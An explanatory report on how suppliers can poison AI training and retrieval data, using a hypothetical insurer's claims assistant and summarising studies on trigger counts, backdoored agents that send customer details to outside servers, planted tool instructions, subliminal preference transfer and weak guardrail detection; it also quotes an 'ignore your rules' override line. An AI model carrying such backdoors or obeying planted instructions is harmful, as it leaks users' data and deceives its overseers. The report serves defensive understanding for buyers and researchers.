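# Data poisoning through suppliers: data brokers, contract labellers, fine-tuning vendors and third-party plug-ins

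## What data poisoning is and how little of it is needed

Data poisoning is deliberately altering the data that an AI model learns from or reads, to change the model's behaviour in a way the attacker wants. The attacker does not have to break into the company that runs the model, because adding some text, labels or a file to that data can be enough. Early research, from around 2012, dealt with simple statistical classifiers. Most current research deals with large language models, which write text and computer code and increasingly take actions such as running a program.

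Businesses that use these models rarely make them. They license a model from one company, buy examples from another and hire a third to adapt the model using those examples. A supplier is any outside party whose data, labour, model, software or service goes into a business's AI system. The chain of suppliers is long. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examined 48 open-source projects that AI systems commonly run on and found that they depend on 11,508 software packages. That count excludes the datasets and the people who label them.

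### How an insurer's claims assistant comes together

A hypothetical insurer that sells motor and home policies wants an assistant that reads a claim file, checks it against the policy and recommends whether a human handler should pay, investigate or refuse the claim.

Building a model starts with pretraining, years before the insurer signs anything. A developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next word well. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and sells access to the result. This is the base model that the insurer or its vendor starts from. Anyone who published a page that the developer later collected had a chance to influence that model.

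The base model hasn't been trained to assess claims the insurer's way, so the insurer pays a vendor to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to fit it to a task. Suppose the dataset holds 40,000 examples, each pairing a claim file with the assessment a good handler would write. Half come from a data broker, a company that collects, combines and sells or licenses datasets it mostly did not create. Contract labellers write the other half. An outside firm or platform pays them to write, tag, rate or compare examples. The vendor trains the model on all the examples and returns either a complete model or an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the base model's behaviour when loaded with it.

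The next stage is preference training. Labellers see two draft assessments of the same claim and mark the better one. The vendor uses these records, called preference data, to make the model more likely to give the kind of answer the labellers chose. If the insurer later wants the assistant to carry out steps by itself, the vendor may also train it on agent traces, which are step-by-step records of another AI agent's inputs and actions.

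Once the assistant goes live, poisoned data can reach the model in two more ways. The first is retrieval. When a handler asks about a claim, the system fetches policy wordings, repair-price lists and the claimant's own papers and gives them to the model to answer from. The second is plug-ins, which are outside software that the model can call or that gives it instructions, such as a vehicle-registration lookup or a ready-made "skill" for drafting refusal letters.

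| Stage | What the insurer gets from it | Outsiders who can write to it | Where the poison ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General language and knowledge | The developer; anyone whose pages the developer collects | Weights |
| Fine-tuning | The insurer's way of assessing claims | Data brokers, contract labellers, the fine-tuning vendor | Weights or adapter |
| Preference training | A leaning towards answers that people rated higher | Contract labellers, the firm that employs them, the vendor | Weights or adapter |
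| Retrieval | Current facts about policies, prices and the claim | Publishers of documents and data feeds; claimants | Document store |
| Plug-ins | Lookups, actions and extra instructions | Makers of tools, tool servers and skills | Tool descriptions, instructions and outputs |

### Backdoors, triggers and what falls outside the term

Suppose one of the labellers has a stake in a repair garage. Among the honest examples, this labeller includes some in which the response to an invoice from that garage is "pay, no inspection needed". If the training works as the labeller intends, the assistant handles every other claim properly but approves that garage's invoices without inspection. A backdoor is planted behaviour like this that appears only under a chosen condition. The trigger is the word, phrase or situation that switches it on, in this case the garage's name.

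Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of tests containing the trigger in which the planted behaviour appears. If testers submit 200 claims with the garage's invoice and the assistant approves 180, the rate is 90%. How often the behaviour appears without the trigger matters just as much to a buyer. A careful attacker wants that rate near zero, because a backdoor that activates on ordinary claims is likely to be noticed. Some poisoning has no trigger, for example when an attacker wants the model to favour one brand everywhere or to work badly.

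Data poisoning is deliberate, unlike careless labelling, which can do as much damage. A tired labeller who approves the wrong claims makes scattered errors, while a poisoner's examples all push the model towards a result the poisoner chose. The buyer sees only the examples and often can't infer intent from a single bad row.

Data theft differs from poisoning in that it takes data out of a system instead of putting it in. A broker that resells the insurer's claim files has stolen data without poisoning anything, although an attacker can also use poisoning to plant a backdoor that leaks data. A one-off malicious instruction is also different from poisoning. A claimant who types "ignore your rules and approve this" into a chat window affects only that conversation. The US standards agency NIST (2025) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI, and the OECD's summary of it lists poisoning, privacy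 attacks, supply-chain attacks, and direct and indirect prompt injection separately. In indirect injection, the instructions reach the model inside a document or web page. Many security researchers would classify a doctored document in the insurer's retrieval store as indirect injection and use "poisoning" only for training data. A wider sense of "poisoning" that includes such documents suits a buyer better, because the same supplier may deliver both kinds of material and the doctored document keeps affecting every handler whose question retrieves it.

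### Poison in the weights and poison in the documents

The more useful distinction for a buyer is between poisoned data that changes the model's weights and poisoned data that the model reads when it answers. Vassilev, in a NIST presentation, similarly divides attacks into those at training time and those at the time of use.

Cesarano and Monperrus explain why the difference matters for repair. A person can read the logic in a prompt template or a script, but nobody can tell what trained weights will do by looking at them, because their behaviour is encoded in numbers shaped by both data and chance. The insurer therefore cannot find and delete a line in the adapter that reads "pay this garage". Once it learns of the backdoor, it can go back to an earlier version, retrain from data it trusts, or train further and hope the behaviour fades.

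A retrieval store is separate from the model, so the insurer can update one without changing the other. If the insurer deletes the doctored document and rebuilds the index, the next answer won't draw on it. Until then, the attack can be very effective. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) reports experiments in which one planted rule, 1.6% of the knowledge base, was retrieved for about 85% of prompts. The poisoned content can also reach the model itself, because many companies log what their systems read and wrote, then reuse the logs as training data. A document that the insurer deletes in June may already have influenced an assessment from March that goes into the next round of fine-tuning.

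### Two hundred and fifty documents

Until October 2025, researchers who studied the poisoning of pretraining data usually expressed the amount an attacker controlled as a percentage of the training set. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training text. A model with 13 billion parameters (also called weights) calls for a training set of about 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The attacker would then have to control 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. On this view, large models were safer than small ones because they were trained on more text.

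Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that view in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The study, by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, remains the standard reference on the question. The team trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on the usual amount of text for each size, about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions and trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

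The planted behaviour was crude. On meeting the trigger, the model was to produce gibberish. The team measured success by perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is, and compared answers with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 points already means visibly damaged text. With 250 documents, models of every size ended more than 200 points up, while 100 documents failed at every size. The arithmetic for the largest model goes like this:

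250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016% of the training set

The same documents make up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's usual 12 billion training tokens. That is more than twenty times their share of the larger model's training data, yet the larger model was just as easy to poison. With 250 documents, the smallest model took the longest to be affected and ended with the least damage. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text they are trained on. Clean text also almost never contains the trigger, so little of it contradicts what the poisoned documents teach, which probably helps the attacker.

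Further runs separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share more finely. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German on a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Runs with the same number of poisoned examples had about the same attack success rate, whatever the share. But the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. The researchers suspect that the model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data, and putting the examples in fewer batches gives it fewer such steps.

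### The same test on fine-tuning

The insurer will never pretrain a model. Its own exposure lies in the 40,000 fine-tuning examples, and here the study comes closer to home.

In one experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples required barely changed as the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One model, trained with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, refused every harmful request without the trigger and complied with 96% of those with it.

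They then repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, using the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sells to the public. In the language-switching version, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

The researchers fitted a curve to these results. With $n$ examples in the dataset and $\beta$ of them poisoned, the attack success rate for GPT-3.5-turbo comes out at roughly

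$$\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

In the formula, the dataset size is the base and the number of poisoned examples is in the exponent, which shrinks by about a tenth with each extra poisoned example. Under this formula, an attacker needs only a handful more poisoned examples for a dataset a hundred times larger. The formula describes only the runs the researchers did, and they warn that other formulas would fit about as well. Training settings mattered far more than dataset size. With 1,000 examples in all, changing the learning rate, which governs how far each example moves the weights, shifted the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate from 20 to 90. The type of behaviour also mattered, and GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it would comply with harmful requests.

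If the insurer's vendor got similar results, the garage owner's friend would need about 50 to 90 examples out of 40,000. A labeller who writes 40 a day could produce that many in under three days. A delivery that is 99.8% clean would still contain 80 bad examples.

That calculation is about an imaginary company, and all the poisoning in the study took place in the researchers' own experiments. They name outside contractors as a possible way into fine-tuning data, but add that how practical this would be "is less well studied". In its own account of the work, Anthropic argues that attackers have always been held back by the difficulty of getting material into a dataset, not by the number of poisoned documents they need. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page, it says, could always make the page longer. This is reassuring about strangers on the internet, but much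 less so about suppliers, whose contracts give them access to the data.

### Whether harder behaviours need more

Backdoors that make a model produce gibberish or switch languages are easy to teach and measure. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against applying the 250-document figure to every backdoor, because the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that the same number could install a complex scheme for leaking data in a frontier model, the kind that leading developers sell. Anthropic makes a similar point, noting that earlier work had already found it harder to backdoor code or bypass safety training than to produce gibberish.

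In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to do software tasks correctly, but also to send the user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached a chosen year. The model's reply mentioned only the legitimate work. Across 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and counted the backdoor as installed when the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. It was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half the data, but installation became common from about 1,000.

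Again, the absolute number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked, but it took roughly ten times as many as switching GPT-3.5-turbo's language. The models and training recipes differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how many more examples a complex attack needs. At that ratio, the insurer's labeller would have to do about a month of bad work instead of three days. Near the threshold, chance played a large part. Four runs with identical data and different random seeds ended with almost the same training error, which would not have looked odd to a vendor monitoring it, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

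Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder attack in which they poisoned only the pretraining text, then gave the models full, clean later training to make them agents that operate a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program. When 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens were poisoned and the trigger could occur naturally on the victim's machine, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the program at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion, so larger models were easier to poison, at least within this narrow range.

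When the team cut the poison from 0.1% to 0.0005% of the text (2,500 documents), the rate fell from 20% to 1.4%, with a single run at each level. These runs used a rare string as the trigger, which was the weaker of their two designs. The 2,500 documents hold around 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study. Because the training set stayed the same size, the number of poisoned documents and their share of the text fell together, so the experiment can't show which was responsible. It does suggest that a few hundred documents would produce very little of this particular behaviour once the developer had finished training the model.

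### Whether further clean training removes it

The 2025 study by Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened the effects of poisoning. When they continued training poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the attack success rate fell slowly. In the Llama experiments, when the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed removed most of their effect, and the attack success rate was nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples. For poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models, 100 corrective examples, in which a German question received an English answer, brought the rate below 30%, but not to zero.

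However, those corrective examples targeted the planted behaviour. The researchers knew that the model would switch to German and trained it not to. The insurer doesn't know about the garage, so it cannot write equivalent examples. Ordinary further training doesn't target the planted behaviour, so the behaviour fades slowly and may not fade at all. In Hu and colleagues' agents, with the naturally occurring trigger, the largest model's attack success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean post-training and 92.7% after the last.

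Further training can strengthen a backdoor that rarely activated before. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned training to teach two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to forward the user's question to an attacker's server. After this stage, the models did so in at most 0.2% of cases. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The data and scoring at this stage were clean, but the attacker's server returned correct answers, which scored well, so training rewarded the models for using it. The rate rose to between 40% and 98% on the kind of question used in training, and to between 13% and 30% on unfamiliar ones.

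The attack requires that the training environment allow outside network access, that the server stay reachable, and that the poisoned examples partly resemble the later training tasks. It failed when only 2% of the earlier data was poisoned. Still, it is risky to assume that a vendor's later training will remove poisoning introduced by a labeller.

### Count, share and the role of clean data

The 2026 experiments show that the outcome depends on the clean data as well as the number of poisoned examples, and in some of them clean data helps the attacker.

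Pallakonda and colleagues found that clean examples keep a backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models showed the backdoor behaviour on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 did. A model trained mostly on poisoned examples learns the behaviour but doesn't learn to limit it to requests with the trigger, so the attacker relies on the buyer's clean data to hide the backdoor.

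Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, produced poisoned data that had no effect by itself. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists for users with other names to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the particular first name appeared, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

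Their explanation is that in the poisoned lists the task and the name always occur together, so training has no reason to credit the German to the name. Clean lists show the task without the name and without the German, and this leaves the name as the thing that predicts it. They put the idea into a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

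Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones on a scale from 0 to 1, and $a$ and $c$ are constants that hold the model near its starting point. With the researchers' illustrative values ($a$ = 50, $c$ = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 0.76. Because of the second term in the denominator, $c/n_p$, a minimum number of poisoned examples is still needed however much clean data there is. In the experiments with Qwen3-8B, that minimum was about 500.

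The clean data had to match the poisoned data, and the rate fell back to zero when general instruction data replaced the ordinary number lists. A company like the insurer does have matching data, because its broker and its labellers both supply claim files in the same format. A buyer could train a trial model on one supplier's batch alone, see nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by merging that batch with the rest. Clarke and colleagues used small models and poison they made themselves, and nobody has yet reported the effect in a commercial dataset.

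Theory is beginning to explain why such small shares of poisoned data work. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates, for a single artificial neuron, how strong a trigger must be as the poisoned share of the data shrinks. If the share falls a hundredfold, a model that only reweighs fixed features of its input needs a trigger ten times stronger. A model that learns its own features, as modern networks do, needs one only about three times stronger, because it builds a dedicated detector for the trigger. The paper's tests on small image datasets showed the same gap. The result does not show that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough whatever the size of the dataset, because the trigger must still get somewhat stronger as the share falls.

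For other kinds of damage, the percentage of poisoned data is still the right measure. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied general loss of quality, with no trigger involved, and found that a model's perplexity on clean text rises as a power of the poisoned share of its training data. Somebody who wants to make the insurer's assistant worse at everything therefore needs more poisoned data when there is more clean data. The percentage also matters for at least one attack that plants a lasting sentiment towards a chosen subject. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

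## Purchased datasets and data brokers

The insurer buys its 20,000 examples from one broker as a single file in one format, but they come from many places, and several companies may have handled each example before the sale. At every handover, somebody could change an example, and the new holder may keep less information about its origin than the previous one did.

### How one example reaches the buyer

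Suppose one example in a purchased dataset consists of a garage's invoice for a new bumper and a claims handler's note recommending payment. Both documents start out in a claims-handling firm's file. The garage, the claimant and the handler can each add false information to that file, but the firm's system still shows who wrote what and when.

A data collector licenses ten years of old claims from the firm and adds text from public web pages, such as court rulings and forum threads about repair disputes. Before passing the claims on, it removes the names of claimants and handlers, policy numbers and dates. Privacy law may well require this, but without those details nobody further down the chain can tell that forty unusual recommendations came from the same handler in the same month.

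The broker buys the collector's batch, merges it with batches from four other sellers and converts everything to one format. Any employee with write access to the merged file can add or change examples. Unless the broker adds a column for the seller, the file won't show which batch each example came from. Even that column would list the collector as the seller, so it wouldn't identify the claims firm.

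The broker then cleans the data by deleting duplicates and dropping examples that an automatic filter scores as poor. It may also have a language model rewrite the handlers' notes in a uniform style, or write extra ones to fill gaps. Whoever sets the filter decides which examples the buyer's model learns from. If a language model rewrites the notes, its supplier also influences the wording of every remaining example. A buyer can't compare the rewritten notes with the originals if the broker has thrown the originals away.

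A second broker may buy part of the dataset, rename it and sell it to the insurer. The vendor shuffles these examples with the labellers' and starts training. If the assistant later approves the wrong invoices, the insurer has to trace the problem back through a shuffled file, two brokers and a collector to a claims firm it has never heard of. Brokers differ in what records they keep, and a careful one could preserve a provenance record at every step. Researchers have tested several of these steps for weaknesses, though on public datasets or ones they made.

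### Text and images from the web

A buyer's copy of a dataset can differ from the one its compiler checked. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten public datasets that contained web addresses and captions but no images. Storage costs, copyright and privacy kept the compilers from distributing the images, so each user had to download them separately. If a website's owner let its domain name lapse, anyone could buy it and put a different image at the old address, and the dataset would still pair that image with the original caption. In 2023, control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions, cost less than $60 a year. The researchers bought a few expired domains, served no images from them and counted more than 800 downloads over six months that they could have poisoned. They also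 showed that a malicious Wikipedia edit made just before a scheduled snapshot would stay in the snapshot even after editors had reversed it.

The compilers could have guarded against swapped images with hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes. Two of the older datasets came with hashes, but nearly all the download tools ignored them. After Carlini and colleagues warned the compilers, six of the ten datasets adopted the check. A hash only confirms that a file is the one the compiler saw, so it doesn't protect against poison that was there from the start. It also raises a false alarm when a website merely resizes a picture. In the download records, users seldom took the billion-image datasets whole. They took smaller datasets that other people had drawn from them and released under new names, so a swapped image would have passed into those as well.

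An attacker can put text on someone else's website by posting a comment. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how much text from comment sections would reach a language model's pretraining data. They scanned about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with their own, then ran the software that developers of open models use to extract and filter text. The extraction step kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that still contained a planted comment, 5.5% passed the filters for formatting, language and quality.

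0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or about 0.13% of all pages

That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset whose filters the team used. At this rate, an attacker would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set. Automated commenting software could do this. But the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 such pages would contain far less poison than the 250 much longer documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

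Poisoned training text had a weak effect on finished models. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text in which 0.1% of the tokens praised one brand over a rival. The largest model then favoured that brand in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary instruction training, the gap shrank to 54.0% against 51.3%. The team posted nothing on live websites, so their estimate does not account for spam filters and moderators. Rephrasing the poisoned text with a language model removed gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false brand claims survived.

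A narrow dataset is probably easier to influence than a general one. Graf and colleagues expect attackers to achieve more in languages with little text online. The same reasoning applies to a broker's collection of a few thousand forum pages about car repairs, where one persistent commenter could account for a noticeable share of the text.

### Poisoned agent traces

If the insurer wants its assistant to look up a vehicle, book an inspection and write to the claimant without a handler's help, it can buy agent traces to train the assistant on. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, mainly from ServiceNow Research and the Mila institute in Quebec, tested what happens when the seller has poisoned some of the traces (*Malice in Agentland*, 2025). They used a simulated online shop in which a customer-service agent calls software tools to find and change orders.

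The researchers added poisoned traces to about 4,000 clean ones. In each poisoned trace, an innocent-looking phrase appeared in a customer's record, and the agent's next step sent the customer's details to an outside server. The agent then finished the job as usual. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the mixture. With 40 poisoned traces, the model never sent out the data. With 80, it did so in 1% of tests, and with 100, in 97%.

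A rise this steep could make a small trial misleading. A buyer who trains on two-fifths of a delivery before paying for the rest would have about 40 of the 100 poisoned traces and might see no sign of the backdoor. The experiment can't confirm this because it kept the amount of clean data fixed, but the fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues suggest the same.

In another set of tests, where the agents operated websites, the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect was 225. Adding about 450 to 45,000 clean examples raised the attack success rate to 99%. Larger models were no safer. In the shop experiment, after training with 200 poisoned traces, models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all leaked data in more than 99% of tests, while a model with 3 billion parameters leaked it in 47%.

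Ordinary performance checks did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models completed about as many tasks as cleanly fine-tuned ones and more than the same models had before fine-tuning, so a buyer would think the data had improved the model. A search for strange strings of characters would also have missed the more effective kind of trigger. When 5% of the web data was poisoned, a trigger in readable English worked in 98% of tests, compared with 8% for a random string of the same length.

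### Poisoning a page or tool that an agent visits

Boisvert and colleagues also describe environment poisoning, in which an attacker plants an instruction in a web page or tool they control, without touching the dataset. Companies that collect traces often record a strong "teacher" agent as it works unsupervised through websites and tools. If the teacher comes across the planted instruction and follows it, the recording pairs the attacker's text with the action the attacker wanted. The collector may then sell this recording in good faith as an example of good work, and a buyer trains a model on it.

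For the shop, the researchers created a tool that appeared to keep compliance logs, but its replies contained instructions for the agent to send the user's details to an outside server. This produced 200 poisoned traces in a set of 4,000. For the web experiment, they planted instructions in pages while the teacher was browsing. Other models gave each recording a goal and scored its quality, and 1,242 poisoned items passed both checks and entered a dataset of 54,000.

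Models are often vulnerable to such instructions even without poisoning. Before fine-tuning, the buyer's model followed the planted instruction in 17% of the shop tests and 41% of the web tests. After fine-tuning on the poisoned traces, which recorded a teacher model following the instruction, it did so in 100% and 92%. The tests reused the wording from data collection, so they don't show how the model would respond to different wording.

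The team then screened all four poisoned datasets with guardrail models, which are ready-made models that flag harmful text. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of poisoned items caught, followed by the false positive rate in per cent.

| Guardrail model | Direct poisoning, web | Direct poisoning, shop | Environment poisoning, web | Environment poisoning, shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
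| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0.0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

No guardrail caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned data. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which caught the most, also flagged half of the clean shop data because it reacted to customers' addresses and card numbers. An insurer's claim files are full of the same kind of information. Detection is difficult because sending data to a server can be a normal step for an agent. Recognizing when it is wrong requires knowing what the customer asked for, and these guardrails mostly judge each step without that context.

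Environment poisoning is easier to spot in principle, because the attacker's instruction is still in the recording. AprielGuard found 69% of the poisoned web items and flagged no clean ones. More than 370 poisoned items would still have remained, above the 225 at which the backdoor first appeared in the direct-poisoning tests. In the shop data, the most sensitive guardrail would have left 158 of the 200 poisoned traces, when 100 had been enough. The researchers calculated these remainders by subtraction and didn't retrain a model on the remaining data.

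### Data written by somebody else's model

A broker can also sell synthetic data, meaning examples that a language model wrote. Poison in this data may be impossible to see in any single example because of an effect called subliminal learning, discovered in 2025. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts how the discoverers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A "student", another copy of the same model, trained on those lists and then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly alters the numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate the numbers acquires a similar shift, which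 in that model also makes it prefer owls. A different model represents owls differently, so the same numbers generally don't teach it the preference.

The effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they trained an adapter but not when they adjusted all the model's weights. It was also weaker when the adapter was too small or too large, or when the standing instructions placed before each conversation changed. This gives the insurer only limited reassurance, because vendors often train adapters, and a sensible vendor would use the same standing instructions in training as in the finished product.

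Gisler and colleagues tested something close to a broker's cleaning step. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins, had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, and discarded any paraphrase that changed the original meaning. Another copy of the model, trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases, named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral model. The increase was still 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was also clear for eagles, but small or absent for three other animals. A broker who uses a model to tidy up claim notes could therefore pass on one of that model's leanings without changing any note's meaning, at least if the buyer uses the same model.

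### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer*, which first appeared in February 2026 and has since been revised, shows that the teacher and student do not have to be the same model. The teachers were Google's Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers told them to love one of four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and to keep their answers short. The teachers then answered the questions in Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 items. The researchers deleted every item that matched any of about 100 words and phrases connected with the target. They also had another model check each item three times and discarded any in which it detected even slight favourable sentiment. The remaining items looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. One typical answer explains an API, which lets programs communicate, as "A software intermediary."

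The researchers trained four student models on this data, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. They then asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country, depending on the target. The students picked up the preference in nearly every combination of teacher, student and target. The main exception was the pro-Stalin data that GPT-4.1 generated, perhaps because GPT-4.1 didn't fully adopt the role. Three more students, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, also picked up the preferences they were tested on, but success rates ranged from 6% to 96%.

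The researchers then tested 11 defences that a buyer could apply to the data. One was a control that deleted a tenth of the items at random. The other ten included counting unusual words, having a language model pick out suspicious items, rewriting every answer with a different model, and looking for clusters in numerical summaries of the text. Some were given information that no real buyer would have, such as a full description of the attack and its target. The word counts and language-model judges caught less than 6% of the poisoned items, about the rate at which they flagged clean ones.

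None of the defences stopped the attack consistently. In tests on GPT-4.1 with Gemma's data, the model named Reagan in 80% of answers after random deletion, 64% after screening by the fully informed judge and 60% after rewriting. A classifier trained on labelled samples of the poison worked best. It cut the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 Mini to zero but left the other three at 34% to 56%. The judges are still worth using because, when given a full description of the attack, they caught every poisoned item in several cruder attacks.

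### Whether mixing sources helps

Every item in the main *Phantom Transfer* datasets was poisoned, which would match the situation of a buyer who gets all its training data from one compromised seller. The attack's success varied with the percentage of poisoned items, not their number, so mixing in data from other sources should weaken it, though this should not weaken an ordinary backdoor.

How much it helps depends on the mixture. If the broker's whole delivery came from a compromised model, half of the insurer's training data would be poisoned, which can be enough to plant a backdoor. In one experiment, *Phantom Transfer* used 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean items to plant one that made models more likely to favour Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan. If the insurer bought equal amounts from ten sellers, each would supply 5% of the training data, and one bad seller would probably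 achieve much less with this method. But each of the ten would also have the chance to slip in the 100 or so examples that an ordinary backdoor may need. And if several of them resell the output of the same model, the insurer has fewer independent sources than sellers.

Poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as a request for a story, passed on the preference far better than answers to questions with fewer acceptable replies. With 5,000 poisoned items about Catholicism, the most open-ended prompts produced the target in more than half of answers, and moderately open ones in less than a fifth. By that measure, a handler's written reasons are better suited to the attack than a column of "pay" and "refuse" labels.

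### Auditing the model and searching the whole dataset

Audits of the trained models sometimes detected poisoning that checks on the data had missed. The simplest method was to ask the model four questions, such as where its loyalty lay, and have GPT-5 judge whether something seemed off. In *Phantom Transfer*, this method flagged the model with the plain pro-Reagan preference in every audit, but it seldom identified Reagan as the subject and also flagged a clean model in 30% of audits. Petri, a program in which one AI model interrogates another, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Among the backdoored models, direct questioning flagged one in 80% of audits and the other three in 20% or fewer, and it never identified the backdoor.

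A different approach is to search the dataset as a whole for the instruction behind it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the idea that if a hidden instruction shaped the answers, a model given that instruction should find them less surprising. Their method, SALVE, looks for the instruction $s$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log p(y \mid x, s)\right]$$

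where $x$ and $y$ are the questions and answers in dataset $D$, and $p$ is the probability that the untouched model gives to an answer. They prove that if the same model wrote the answers under a hidden instruction, no other instruction fits better on average. An exact search is too hard, so SALVE first optimises the instruction as a set of numbers, then asks the model to put it into words and keeps the wording that fits the data best. In 18 of 20 runs on number lists, the recovered text named the teacher's favourite animal.

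SALVE also worked on data that real people and models had produced for other purposes. The team took 740,000 existing pairs of answers, each marked with the better one, and selected the 25,000 that agreed most with a hidden instruction to flatter the user. Models trained on this selection became more sycophantic, although the team had written no new text and changed no labels. Selecting for malicious behaviour also worked, and both effects appeared in models unrelated to the one that made the selection. A party in a resale chain can therefore poison data just by filtering it. For almost all of the five models tested, at least one of three SALVE runs recovered text that pointed to the hidden trait, and SALVE raised almost no false alarms on random selections.

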